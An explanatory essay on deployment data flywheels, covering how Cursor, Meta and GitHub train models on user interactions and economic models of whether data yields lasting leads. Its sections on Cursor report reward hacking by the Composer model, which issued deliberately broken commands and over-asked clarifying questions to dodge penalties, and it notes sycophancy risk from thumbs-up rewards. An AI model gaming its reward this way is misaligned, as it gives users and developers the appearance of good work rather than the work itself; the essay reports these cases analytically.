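# Deployment data and which AI developers pull ahead

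## What is a deployment data flywheel?

A deployment data flywheel is a loop in which people use an AI product, the developer trains on records of that use, and the improved product draws more use. A flywheel is a heavy wheel that takes effort to start and then keeps turning on its own momentum. The management writer Jim Collins made it a business metaphor in his 2001 book *Good to Great*, and technology companies later applied it to data. If the loop works as the metaphor suggests, an early lead in users gives a developer a better model, which attracts more users, until rivals can no longer catch up.

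Products that learn from their users are older than chatbots. The Boston University economist Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, counts Google search, Google Maps and Spotify as products with naturally strong feedback loops, because each use reveals what the person wanted and the learning is automatic. In 2018, language researchers were asking whether user feedback could improve machine translation, and in 2022 Shuster and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to keep learning after release (both works are cited in *Learning through Discernment*, 2026). Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a large-scale production system that logs millions of real conversations, selects the useful ones, annotates them and trains the next version on the result.

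Some engineers use the term more loosely. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "data flywheel" for an agent that operates software through its graphical interface. The developers sort the model's own attempts at tasks by quality and feed them back into training, without any customers taking part. This kind of loop gives no special advantage to the company with the most users, so it is not a deployment data flywheel.

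### One request, from prompt to new model

Coding assistants show the loop most clearly, because a programmer's response to a suggestion is visible in the code. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, an AI code editor, in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product has since been renamed, as *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reported, but its engineers described their methods under the name Cursor.

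Suppose a programmer asks Cursor's model, Composer, to make a sign-up form refuse empty email addresses. Composer reads the relevant files and proposes an edit. The programmer keeps it, rewrites it, throws it out or types an irritated follow-up, and software inside the editor turns that response into a signal. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the rest of the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor pools billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' exchanges with the current version, and condenses the responses into numerical rewards. It uses these to calculate how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It then tests the adjusted model to check that nothing has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. One programmer's response has very little effect,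 because the signal is noisy and only large batches yield progress.

The reported gains are modest. In an A/B test, which serves different versions to different users at the same time, Cursor found that edits from the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many training cycles these gains took.

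Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, learns from a simpler signal, which is whether the user accepts a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates this with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so a model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when it estimates that *p* is above 25%. (The production reward is more complicated.) The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while users were interrupted less often.

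### Models, training and kinds of data

Composer started from a base model rather than from Cursor's data. A base model here means a model before a developer trains it further on data from its own product. Making one usually involves an expensive first pass of training on large text collections. The training after that pass, which makes a model useful and well behaved, is called post-training. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so anyone may download its trained parameters and continue the training.

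Much post-training is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. With Tab, the score comes directly from the user's keystroke. Often, however, nobody has rated the answer that needs a score. A developer can then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions as scores.

Interaction data are records of what users ask an AI product, what it answers or does, and how they respond. For example, GitHub, a coding platform owned by Microsoft, says it may collect prompts, the code around the cursor, suggestions the user accepted or modified, file names, movements between files, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users of its Copilot assistant. Text scraped from the web contains little of this because people rarely publish the steps that led to their finished work. AI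 developers can also pay people to write example answers or rate the model's answers.

GitHub's work on a model to predict a programmer's next edit is good evidence that models can learn things from records of behaviour that they cannot learn from finished text. GitHub first trained on pull requests, the packaged changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious about editing unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the final state of the code but omit the order of the changes, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right move was to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions, and the model it trained on those was the first to beat the ordinary ones. A small, carefully chosen set worked better than a larger, rougher one. The episode also shows that a developer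 can get such records without drawing on its customers.

A developer can have the right to train on interaction data without owning it. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), individual Copilot users still own their prompts and the model's suggestions, but they grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on both unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt. A developer whose customers are mostly companies may therefore be able to train on much less interaction data than it handles.

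### The flywheel thesis

According to the flywheel thesis, control of interaction data, more than model quality from other sources, determines which AI developers pull ahead. The thesis depends on three links, all of which must hold and each of which can fail separately. First, use improves the model. Second, the gain keeps growing with volume, and rivals cannot get the same gain another way. Third, the gain brings more users.

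Usage data can fail to improve a model when it contains too little information or when the information is too hard to extract. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), which reports on a robot working in a university library, places the useful tasks between those so easy that the model learns little and those so hard that people must label the data by hand. The training signal can also mislead. Composer at one stage issued deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding such cases and the model was never penalized for them. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. A large user base does not guarantee steady progress either. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates for its edit-prediction model over one summer, and none was good enough to replace the version already in service.

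The claim about volume and rivals is the most demanding of the three and the easiest to overlook. A model may learn a great deal from its first million users and almost nothing from its hundredth million. Even if it keeps learning, a competitor might buy similar data, pay people to produce it, or train its own model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Who benefits also depends on a distinction Hagiu makes between across-user and within-user learning. Across-user learning pools many people's data and improves the product for everyone, including newcomers, so it favours the company with the most users. Within-user learning improves the product for one person or firm using that customer's own history. This makes it harder for existing customers to leave, but gives new customers no reason to prefer the larger company.

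The gain may not bring more users, because people choose products for their price, out of habit, or because their employer bought a licence, and few would notice a 3% drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Many also multi-home, meaning they use several competing products at the same time. A programmer who does this supplies interaction data to several developers.

### Ahead in what?

"Pulling ahead" can refer to capability (what a developer's models can do), market share (its products' share of total use) or revenue. These diverge more often than the flywheel picture implies. Cursor's annualised revenue, its current pace projected over a year, reached $3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to The Decoder, while it relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor had paying customers and rich interaction data, but its suppliers had stronger models. Having many users also does not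 guarantee high income. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering, reports about 550 million monthly users across the social network X and the AI model Grok in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. The company's AI segment took in $818 million that quarter and made an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion.

The thesis is mainly about capability, so the outcome to look for is concentration of capability, where one developer or a handful can do things with AI that the others cannot match. Market concentration is easier to calculate because shares of use add up to 100%, and economists can square and sum them to get a standard index. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, charted website visits and company valuations, which reflect popularity and investors' expectations. Capability has no fixed total to divide,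 since five developers can all have excellent models even if one of them has nearly all the users.

It makes more sense to measure how far the leader is ahead. This could mean comparing the leader's score with the runner-up's on the same tests, counting the developers within a set margin of the top, or estimating how many months a follower needs to reach the leader's current score. Months are probably the most informative unit, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. It also matters whether the same developer stays in front through several rounds of releases. Any such measure has to account for cost, because which developer leads can depend on how much the user is willing to spend. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a coding index when those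 models ran at lower reasoning settings. A task cost $0.44 with Composer in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

### Believers and doubters

Fortune (2024) made an early version of the argument when Meta was preparing to offer its Llama 3 model to more than 3 billion daily users. It argued that the resulting interaction data "could help Meta pull ahead in the AI race". Competitors copied technical breakthroughs within months, and big budgets had given nobody a lasting lead, so more and better data was the remaining candidate. That is a reason to look at data, but it hardly shows that data will produce a lasting lead.

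Developers have since acted on the idea. GitHub began training on individual customers' interactions in April 2026. It said data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but published no figures. In its prospectus, SpaceX valued Cursor at $60 billion for a possible acquisition and said it expected Cursor's "developer interaction data", including prompts, iteration cycles and design decisions, to improve the training of Grok. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, and SpaceX would also be buying a popular product and a way to distribute its models, so we cannot tell from the price what the data alone were worth.

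Cursor, however, had plenty of interaction data and wanted the deal for computing power. The Decoder, citing the company's blog, reports that a shortage of computing power had held back the training of Cursor's own models. SpaceX describes a self-reinforcing advantage that needs no user data, in which cheaper computing leads to better models and wider adoption.

Hagiu accepts that data improve products but doubts that the advantage usually lasts. Hagiu argues that strong, fully automatic loops are rare, and that most companies have to keep paying to gather, clean and process their data. Challengers can also buy data more easily than they can win users, and can use public datasets and open models to offset an incumbent's advantage. Hagiu makes an exception for companies with unique customer data, and noted in January 2024 that chatbot makers had become much better at getting feedback from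 their users. It is unclear whether chatbot and coding data now belong in that exception, and much of the thesis depends on the answer.

Vipra and Korinek expect concentration too, but mainly for other reasons. Training a leading model is expensive and serving one more user costs little, so the largest producer has the lowest average cost and the market tends towards natural monopoly. They treat data as one scarce input among several, alongside computing power and talent. On this view, a few developers could dominate even if none of them trained on user conversations, so a concentrated market would not by itself confirm the flywheel thesis.

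Farming has had the same kind of dispute for longer. For years, makers of tractors and combine harvesters have collected telemetry (data a machine records about its own operation and sends to its maker or another party) from equipment their customers own. Disputes over this data and over repairs have led to contracts, data cooperatives (organisations owned by the people whose data they hold), court orders, and right-to-repair laws that require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and information for repairs.

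## How does use of an AI product become a better model?

A developer can train on interaction data only where its terms allow it, and the terms for consumer chatbots nearly always do. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. (Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon relies on a notice in its chatbot's interface.) *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* (Christakis) reports the same default for five chatbots, including Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Training on chats by default was still the norm in September 2026, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

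Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. It had previously trained only on chats from users who switched the setting on. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic presented the change as a choice that existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Users could still change the setting when Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026.

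Business customers get the opposite default. Anthropic's change excluded its products for companies, governments and schools, as well as its API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. OpenAI trains on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, but it trains on data from business accounts and the API only if the customer opts in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. GitHub has made the same distinction since April 2026. A programmer's work in Claude Code may therefore help train the next model if she uses a personal plan, but not if she uses her employer's account. As a result, developers probably can't train on much of the most skilled work people do with these systems.

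Privacy settings do not always keep data out of training. Christakis found that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. GitHub does not train on private code in storage, but it may train on fragments that Copilot processes while the owner is working. GitHub also withholds interaction data from the outside AI developers that supply models, so it can learn from its users even when the developer of the underlying model may not.

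Developers cannot always widen these permissions. Meta planned new terms for autumn 2026 that, as first drafted, would have required business accounts to let it train on content from their websites. This was published material rather than interaction data, but Meta still suspended the plan in November after protests from journalists and users and a temporary injunction from a Norwegian court (Cole 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*). Internal controls also matter. While SpaceX was buying Cursor in the summer of 2026, Cursor engineers found a potential problem, and staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

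### From conversation to training data at Meta

Permission to train on conversations is not enough, because raw conversations are repetitive, full of personal details and mostly unrated. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta dealt with these problems when developing the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It tested the first seven mostly with its own staff and contractors, launched the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and then released eight more.

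Meta begins each round by discarding conversations that fail privacy or safety checks. To remove near-duplicates, it converts the remaining prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It also adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are the opening turn of a conversation and no single character accounts for more than 3%. Without that cap, conversations with a few popular characters could dominate the training data.

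Annotators then read the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Some also chat with the characters and rate each turn as it comes.

Annotators' choices between replies train a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. The model estimates the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73% and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

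The next step produces examples for the chat model to imitate. Meta takes a prompt from real traffic, generates several replies, scores them and keeps the best one if its score passes a set threshold, a method called rejection sampling. Some of the replies may come from much larger models that Meta trained in parallel but did not release in the product. These have 405 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the deployed model. Meta mixes the selected replies with safety examples, internal conversations and the general post-training data for its Llama models.

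The last step is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the reward model's scores for its new replies to users' prompts. Meta favours prompts with widely varying scores, since the model sometimes answers these well and sometimes badly.

Users therefore supply mainly the prompts and the conversations around them. Annotators supply most of the judgement, and models write most of the replies.

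### What the versions achieved

Meta tested each new version against the one in service for seven days, typically giving each 10% of traffic. It measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product. Depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at all, for example the number of messages they sent. The table also gives the reward model's win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which it rated the new version's reply above the old one's.

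| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
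| 13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's summary says that seven of the eight versions gained on both measures. In the detailed results, seven versions gained on each measure taken separately, but only six gained on both, because breadth dipped slightly with version 8. On each measure, five of the gains were statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

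The other headline result, a rise in instruction following from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7, has little to do with the public's conversations, because both versions predate the public launch. The figures are scores on IFEval, a standard test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions. The Llama model that Meta used as its baseline scored 87.5%, so the rise brought the chat model back towards an ordinary model's level. After launch, the score ranged between 81% and 87%. The rate at which the model broke its character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7 and 5.8% in the first version after launch. Meta credits this fall to the annotators, who labelled and corrected the violations.

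### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. Among real users, however, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

A reward model is reliable only for replies that resemble the ones it learned from. If reinforcement learning pushes the chat model too far, it starts producing replies of a kind that annotators never rated, and the reward model's scores for them are little better than guesses. Some of those scores are too high, and training pushes the chat model toward the replies that receive them. The win rate on internal traffic had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning sign. Meta concluded that version 12 had overfit to peculiarities of the user traffic used to train the reward model instead of becoming more engaging in general.

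Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aims for about 60%. Its own results only weakly support that rule, since version 11 reached 66.5% on user traffic and version 14 reached 68.1%, and both were among the most successful releases. The gap between the two kinds of traffic better distinguishes the failure, version 12 (27 points), from version 14 (about 11) and version 11 (3). Any threshold is tentative with only one clear failure to learn from. Conversations with staff and contractors, which any well-funded developer could arrange, exposed a fault that did not show up in the much larger body of user data.

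### Why users' reactions were a poor reward

Meta trained models to predict five user reactions: whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write a comment. It kept only the predictions for continuing and for the thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling, though it could have skipped the annotators and rewarded the chat model directly for pleasing users.

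But the reactions often depended on something other than the quality of the reply. People tended to ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer, which taught the predictor to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when saying thanks and goodbye, which favoured flattery and could lead to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Approval rates also differed between topics, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so the predictor could score well by recognising the topic.

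Explicit ratings are scarce, too. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers staff questions at the chip maker NVIDIA. About 800 of the company's more than 30,000 employees were asking it some 2,000 questions a week. In three months the assistant received 495 thumbs-down ratings, or roughly one for every fifty questions at that pace. Engineers traced 26 of them to a single fault, in which the system passed a question to the wrong specialist component. For instance, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component that handled public holidays.

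Those few complaints were still useful because they helped the engineers work out where to look. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that directed questions with a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model, which chose correctly 96% of the time and responded 70% faster. The improvement was mostly in cost and speed. A small company with a few hundred attentive users could have found the same fault.

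### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor relies much more directly on what users do. Its autocomplete model, Tab, runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, for a total of more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or reject almost every suggestion.

An earlier way to use such verdicts was to filter. GitHub Copilot, as an outside programmer worked out in 2022, had a small separate model that looked at eleven features of the situation and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to learn when to stay silent, and used a policy gradient method. A policy here is the rule by which the model chooses an action, such as showing a certain suggestion or showing nothing. The method adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, in the direction

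E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*; *θ*)],

where *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the action, *R* is the reward and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. The gradient, ∇, is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less so, and E means taking the average over many cases.

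The average is correct only if the actions come from the model that Cursor is adjusting, and each update changes that model. Cursor therefore needs data from the current version, called on-policy data, and has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next. For Tab, one round takes one and a half to two hours.

A large user base has a clear technical benefit in this kind of training, because it supplies data faster. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab handles about 25 to 33 million in each round. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need about a week to gather as many. Cursor does not say how many it needs, and a smaller batch might do nearly as well.

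Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks, is harder to train this way because a single task can involve many steps and the user's verdict is less clear. Like its competitors, Cursor trains the model mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these simulate the computer well but not the user, and that live use removes this mismatch. In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, the wait for a response fell by 10.3%, while lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups changed by only 2–3%. Users' reactions may have had little to do with the shorter wait.

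Live training gave Composer new ways to cheat. It issued deliberately broken commands until Cursor began counting them as failures. A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing no code, so it began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some such questions are helpful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the model would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

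Meta's thumbs-up predictor scored clarifying questions too low, while Cursor's reward scored them too high. In both cases users behaved sensibly, and the fault lay in how engineers had turned their behaviour into a number. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users notice when they are not getting what they want. That is plausible for broken commands, but Cursor discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring. Developers that release several versions a day, and outsiders who might want to audit them, have little time to spot such problems.

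Feedback will also change as the products do. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users will then give feedback less often, but each response should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

### How much of the gain came from users?

Most of the measured improvements are small, but they can accumulate. If all of Meta's post-launch results had lasted, and each version had been tested against the one before it, the eight changes would compound to gains of about 21% in breadth of engagement and 74% in depth. This estimate is generous, because a one-week test cannot show whether people stay interested. Meta also says that new models did not account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

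Some of the gain came from product features and better algorithms. In version 9, Meta let users ask the characters for pictures, and breadth rose by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's improvement. The next version's gain came mainly from letting the characters send pictures unprompted. In another test, Meta changed only the reinforcement learning method, keeping the same starting model and data, and breadth rose by 1.52%.

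The best evidence for the value of continuing use comes from an experiment in which Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Reward models also became less accurate as their training data aged. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted only 57.5% of their choices in a batch from that December, where guessing would get 50%. A model whose training included the newer data predicted 74.2%. A developer that stops collecting data would apparently fall behind quite soon, at least in a product like this one.

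Use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. Meta found from live traffic that its AI characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. It collected examples and retrained the model, and the error rate on a deliberately difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Such gains are valuable to the people affected, but a developer that knows about a fault needs relatively few examples to fix it.

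None of this made Meta's model more capable in general. Version 14 scored 58.7% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama baseline, and 55.8% on a test of basic programming, compared with 86.0%. The two were about level on general knowledge. Meta was aiming for engaging conversation, so these scores don't mean it failed, but the most thoroughly documented flywheel is little evidence that usage data produces a lead in capability. Cursor's results are more relevant, since code that users keep usually works, but they are also much smaller.

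To measure what users' data contributed, a developer would have to train two models from the same base, with the same methods, computing power and number of annotators. One would learn from customers' conversations and the other from prompts written by paid testers or other models. Random groups of users would then try both. Training further models on 1% or 10% of the customer data would show whether the amount matters. Neither Meta's nor Cursor's published tests include this comparison. In Meta's experiment on fresh prompts, even the weaker model had learned from users.

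The versions that Meta built before launch are the closest thing to a control. Human judges preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2%, a substantial improvement with almost no public use. GitHub could also have compared models with and without interaction data, because it built its first Copilot models from public code and hand-made examples and only later added interaction data from Microsoft employees, but it published no figures for the gain.

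## When does having more users give a lasting lead?

A company can learn from its users and still lose its lead, because rivals with fewer users learn too. How long it stays ahead depends on how much it still learns from each additional user and on what rivals can do to catch up. Economists who have modelled this competition disagree about how much an early lead in data matters.

### Two firms and their learning curves

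Hagiu's doubts about lasting data advantages rest on a formal model developed with Julian Wright of the National University of Singapore. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, imagine an incumbent and an entrant that compete over an endless series of periods. Each customer buys one product per period and values firm *i*'s product at

*s*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ).

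Here *s*ᵢ is what the product would be worth without any customer data, and *N*ᵢ is the number of customers the firm has served so far. The learning curve, *f*ᵢ, is the value added by that experience, usually up to some ceiling. The firms have the same costs, know everything about each other and compete on price. Customers are all alike, so whichever firm makes the better offer in a period serves everyone.

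With these assumptions one firm always takes the whole market, and the data it gains by winning help it to keep winning. What the model determines is which firm that will be. The entrant (E) wins if its product without data is better than the incumbent's (I) by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) Σ δʲ [*f*_I(*N*_I + *j*) − *f*_E(*N*_E + *j*)], summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight firms give to next period's profit relative to this period's. The bracket is the gap between what the incumbent would know after serving everyone for *j* more periods and what the entrant would know if it had served everyone instead. Δ averages these gaps, giving more weight to the near future. Today's gap is only the *j* = 0 term, so an entrant whose curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer can win even if it starts with much less data.

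An entrant that expects to learn a lot will sell below cost to attract the customers it can learn from. Hagiu and Wright prove that in their basic model the winner is always the firm that creates more total value over time. Customers don't necessarily share in that value, because the winner only has to match the loser's best offer, which gets worse as the loser falls further behind.

The result changes if both products have to be free. Neither firm can then undercut the other, and customers choose the product that is better today, so the entrant has to close the whole current gap at once. AI products with free versions are somewhere in between, since a developer can still attract users with higher usage limits or a stronger free model.

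In the basic model, customers' beliefs about what others will choose do not affect the outcome, because anyone who chooses badly can switch in the next period. These beliefs matter if the product improves while people are using it, or if a single purchase commits customers for several periods. Each customer then wants the product that others will choose, because that product will improve the most. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, it can win even when the entrant would have created more value.

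### Why network effects usually last longer

A network effect exists when a product is worth more to each user because other people use it, as with a telephone network or a marketplace. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) argues that data loops, in which a product improves by learning from its users' data, usually protect a company less well than network effects do. Users of such a product need only the improvements, which a rival with fewer users can sometimes match.

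The benefits of user data also tend to run out sooner than network effects do. One more seller still makes a large marketplace slightly more useful, but a company may learn most of what it can from the data of fairly few customers, sometimes just a few big farms, hospitals or law firms. Newcomers also benefit because users judge a product on what it offers now and rarely think about how much it will improve if others adopt it.

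Craigslist, a classified advertising website, shows that a network effect can require little effort. Buyers went there because sellers did, and according to Hagiu, it took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and no ratings or reviews. Meta's AI characters, by contrast, improved only because annotators and engineers kept working on each new version.

### Why a market might tip

Jens Prüfer of Tilburg University and Christoph Schottmüller of the University of Cologne reach a much more worrying conclusion. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, describe two firms that take turns investing in quality. Users choose partly on quality, and each user brings in the same revenue, for example from advertising. Raising quality by *x* costs a firm

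γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*),

where *D* is its share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of user data. A firm that served everyone pays only the first term, while a firm that served nobody pays an extra α*x*. The larger firm can therefore improve more cheaply, which brings it more users and makes its next improvement cheaper still.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that such a market tips from almost any starting point, meaning that one firm ends up with all or nearly all the users. The range of initial quality gaps that would keep both firms in business shrinks exponentially with the number of periods. For the values in one of their illustrations (α = 0.4 and γ = 1), their formula implies that less than 7% of the original range is left after 30 periods.

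Once the market has tipped, the loser stops investing because the winner could match any improvement at lower cost. The winner then has little reason to improve either. An entrant with the same technology as the winner can take over only if it wins more than half the market immediately after launch. An entrant with better technology can start with a smaller share, but its advantage has to be substantial.

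Prüfer and Schottmüller also argue that dominance can spread from one market to another, as when Google used geographical queries from its search engine to improve Google Maps. But old data don't always fit the new task. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, cite x.ai, a company whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder wasn't worried about Google's enormous stores of email and calendar data, because they contained no examples of a person negotiating with an AI agent.

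### What the two models disagree about

Both models predict that one firm will end up dominant, so we could not use the existence of a concentrated market to determine which is right. They differ on how easily a better entrant can displace the firm that starts with more data, mostly because of two assumptions.

One difference between the models is pricing. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can sell at a loss to gain users. Prüfer and Schottmüller fix the revenue per user, so their entrant can compete only on quality, which costs it more to provide than it costs its rival.

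The other is about whether learning has a limit. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, quality has no upper limit, and user data make improvements cheaper however good the product already is. They acknowledge that with a limit, a smaller firm that kept some customers would eventually catch up. Hagiu and Wright's main result also holds when learning has no limit, so the ability to cut prices still makes a difference in that case.

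AI developers compete on price, at least for subscriptions and business contracts. There may well be a limit to how much models can learn from users, even though there is no known limit to what models can do. For Prüfer and Schottmüller's mechanism to determine who leads in capability, interaction data would have to lower the cost of nearly all kinds of improvement, including those that now come from larger base models. Meta's chat model became more engaging but remained worse than an ordinary Llama model at mathematics and programming, which suggests that interaction data helps with a narrower range of improvements.

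### A worked example

Suppose a product's quality is

*b* + *A* · *n*/(*n* + *k*),

where *b* is the quality of the base model, *n* is the number of interactions the developer has learned from and *A* is the most that interaction data can add, here 20 points. The constant *k* is the number of interactions that yields half of that gain. A small *k* means that the curve flattens early. The incumbent has 1 billion interactions and the entrant has 100 million. The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on.

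| *k* | Incumbent's gain from data | Entrant's gain from data | Incumbent's lead | Lead if the entrant's base model is 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 19.8 | 18.2 | 1.6 | −3.4 |
| 316 million | 15.2 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 billion | 10.0 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −4.8 |

The incumbent has ten times as much data in every row, yet its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than 10 points. If *k* is 10 million, both firms have learned nearly everything they can, and an entrant with a base model 5 points better pulls ahead. If *k* is 1 billion, the same base model leaves the entrant 3.2 points behind. If *k* is 100 billion, neither firm has enough data to learn much. More users help most when the curve bends between the two firms' data volumes. In this example, the incumbent stays ahead of an entrant with a base model 5 points better only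 if *k* is between about 41 million and 2.5 billion.

Even a large lead may not last. Suppose *k* is 1 billion and both firms' data grow tenfold, to 10 billion interactions for the incumbent and 1 billion for the entrant. The lead is still 8.2 points. After another tenfold increase it falls to 1.6 points, although the incumbent still has ten times as much data.

Price competition can give the entrant a chance sooner. Suppose *k* is 1 billion, the winner of each period gains another billion interactions, and firms value next period's profit at 90% of this period's. If customers value every point of quality equally, Hagiu and Wright's threshold Δ is only about 1.4 points, compared with a current gap of 8.2, because an entrant that won the market would learn so quickly. An entrant with a base model 5 points better could afford to sell at a loss until it caught up, provided that investors would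 fund the losses and customers would switch for a lower price. If both products had to be free, the entrant would lose.

### Where the curve flattens

No developer has published a value of *k* for its product, but some research bears on the shape of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a language model gains when developers have more comparisons between pairs of answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, had it make up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the results. The gain grew roughly in proportion to

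√min{log *M*, *K*},

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* limits how far training may move the model from its original behaviour. More data therefore help only if the developer also lets the model change more. If it changes too much for the amount of data, the reward model's scores become unreliable, as happened with Meta's version 12.

This curve soon becomes very shallow, although it has no ceiling. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 11%. If the formula held at much larger volumes, going from 100 million to 1 billion would raise the gain by about 6%. An incumbent that had gained 20 points from 1 billion comparisons would then lead an entrant with 100 million by only 1.1 points.

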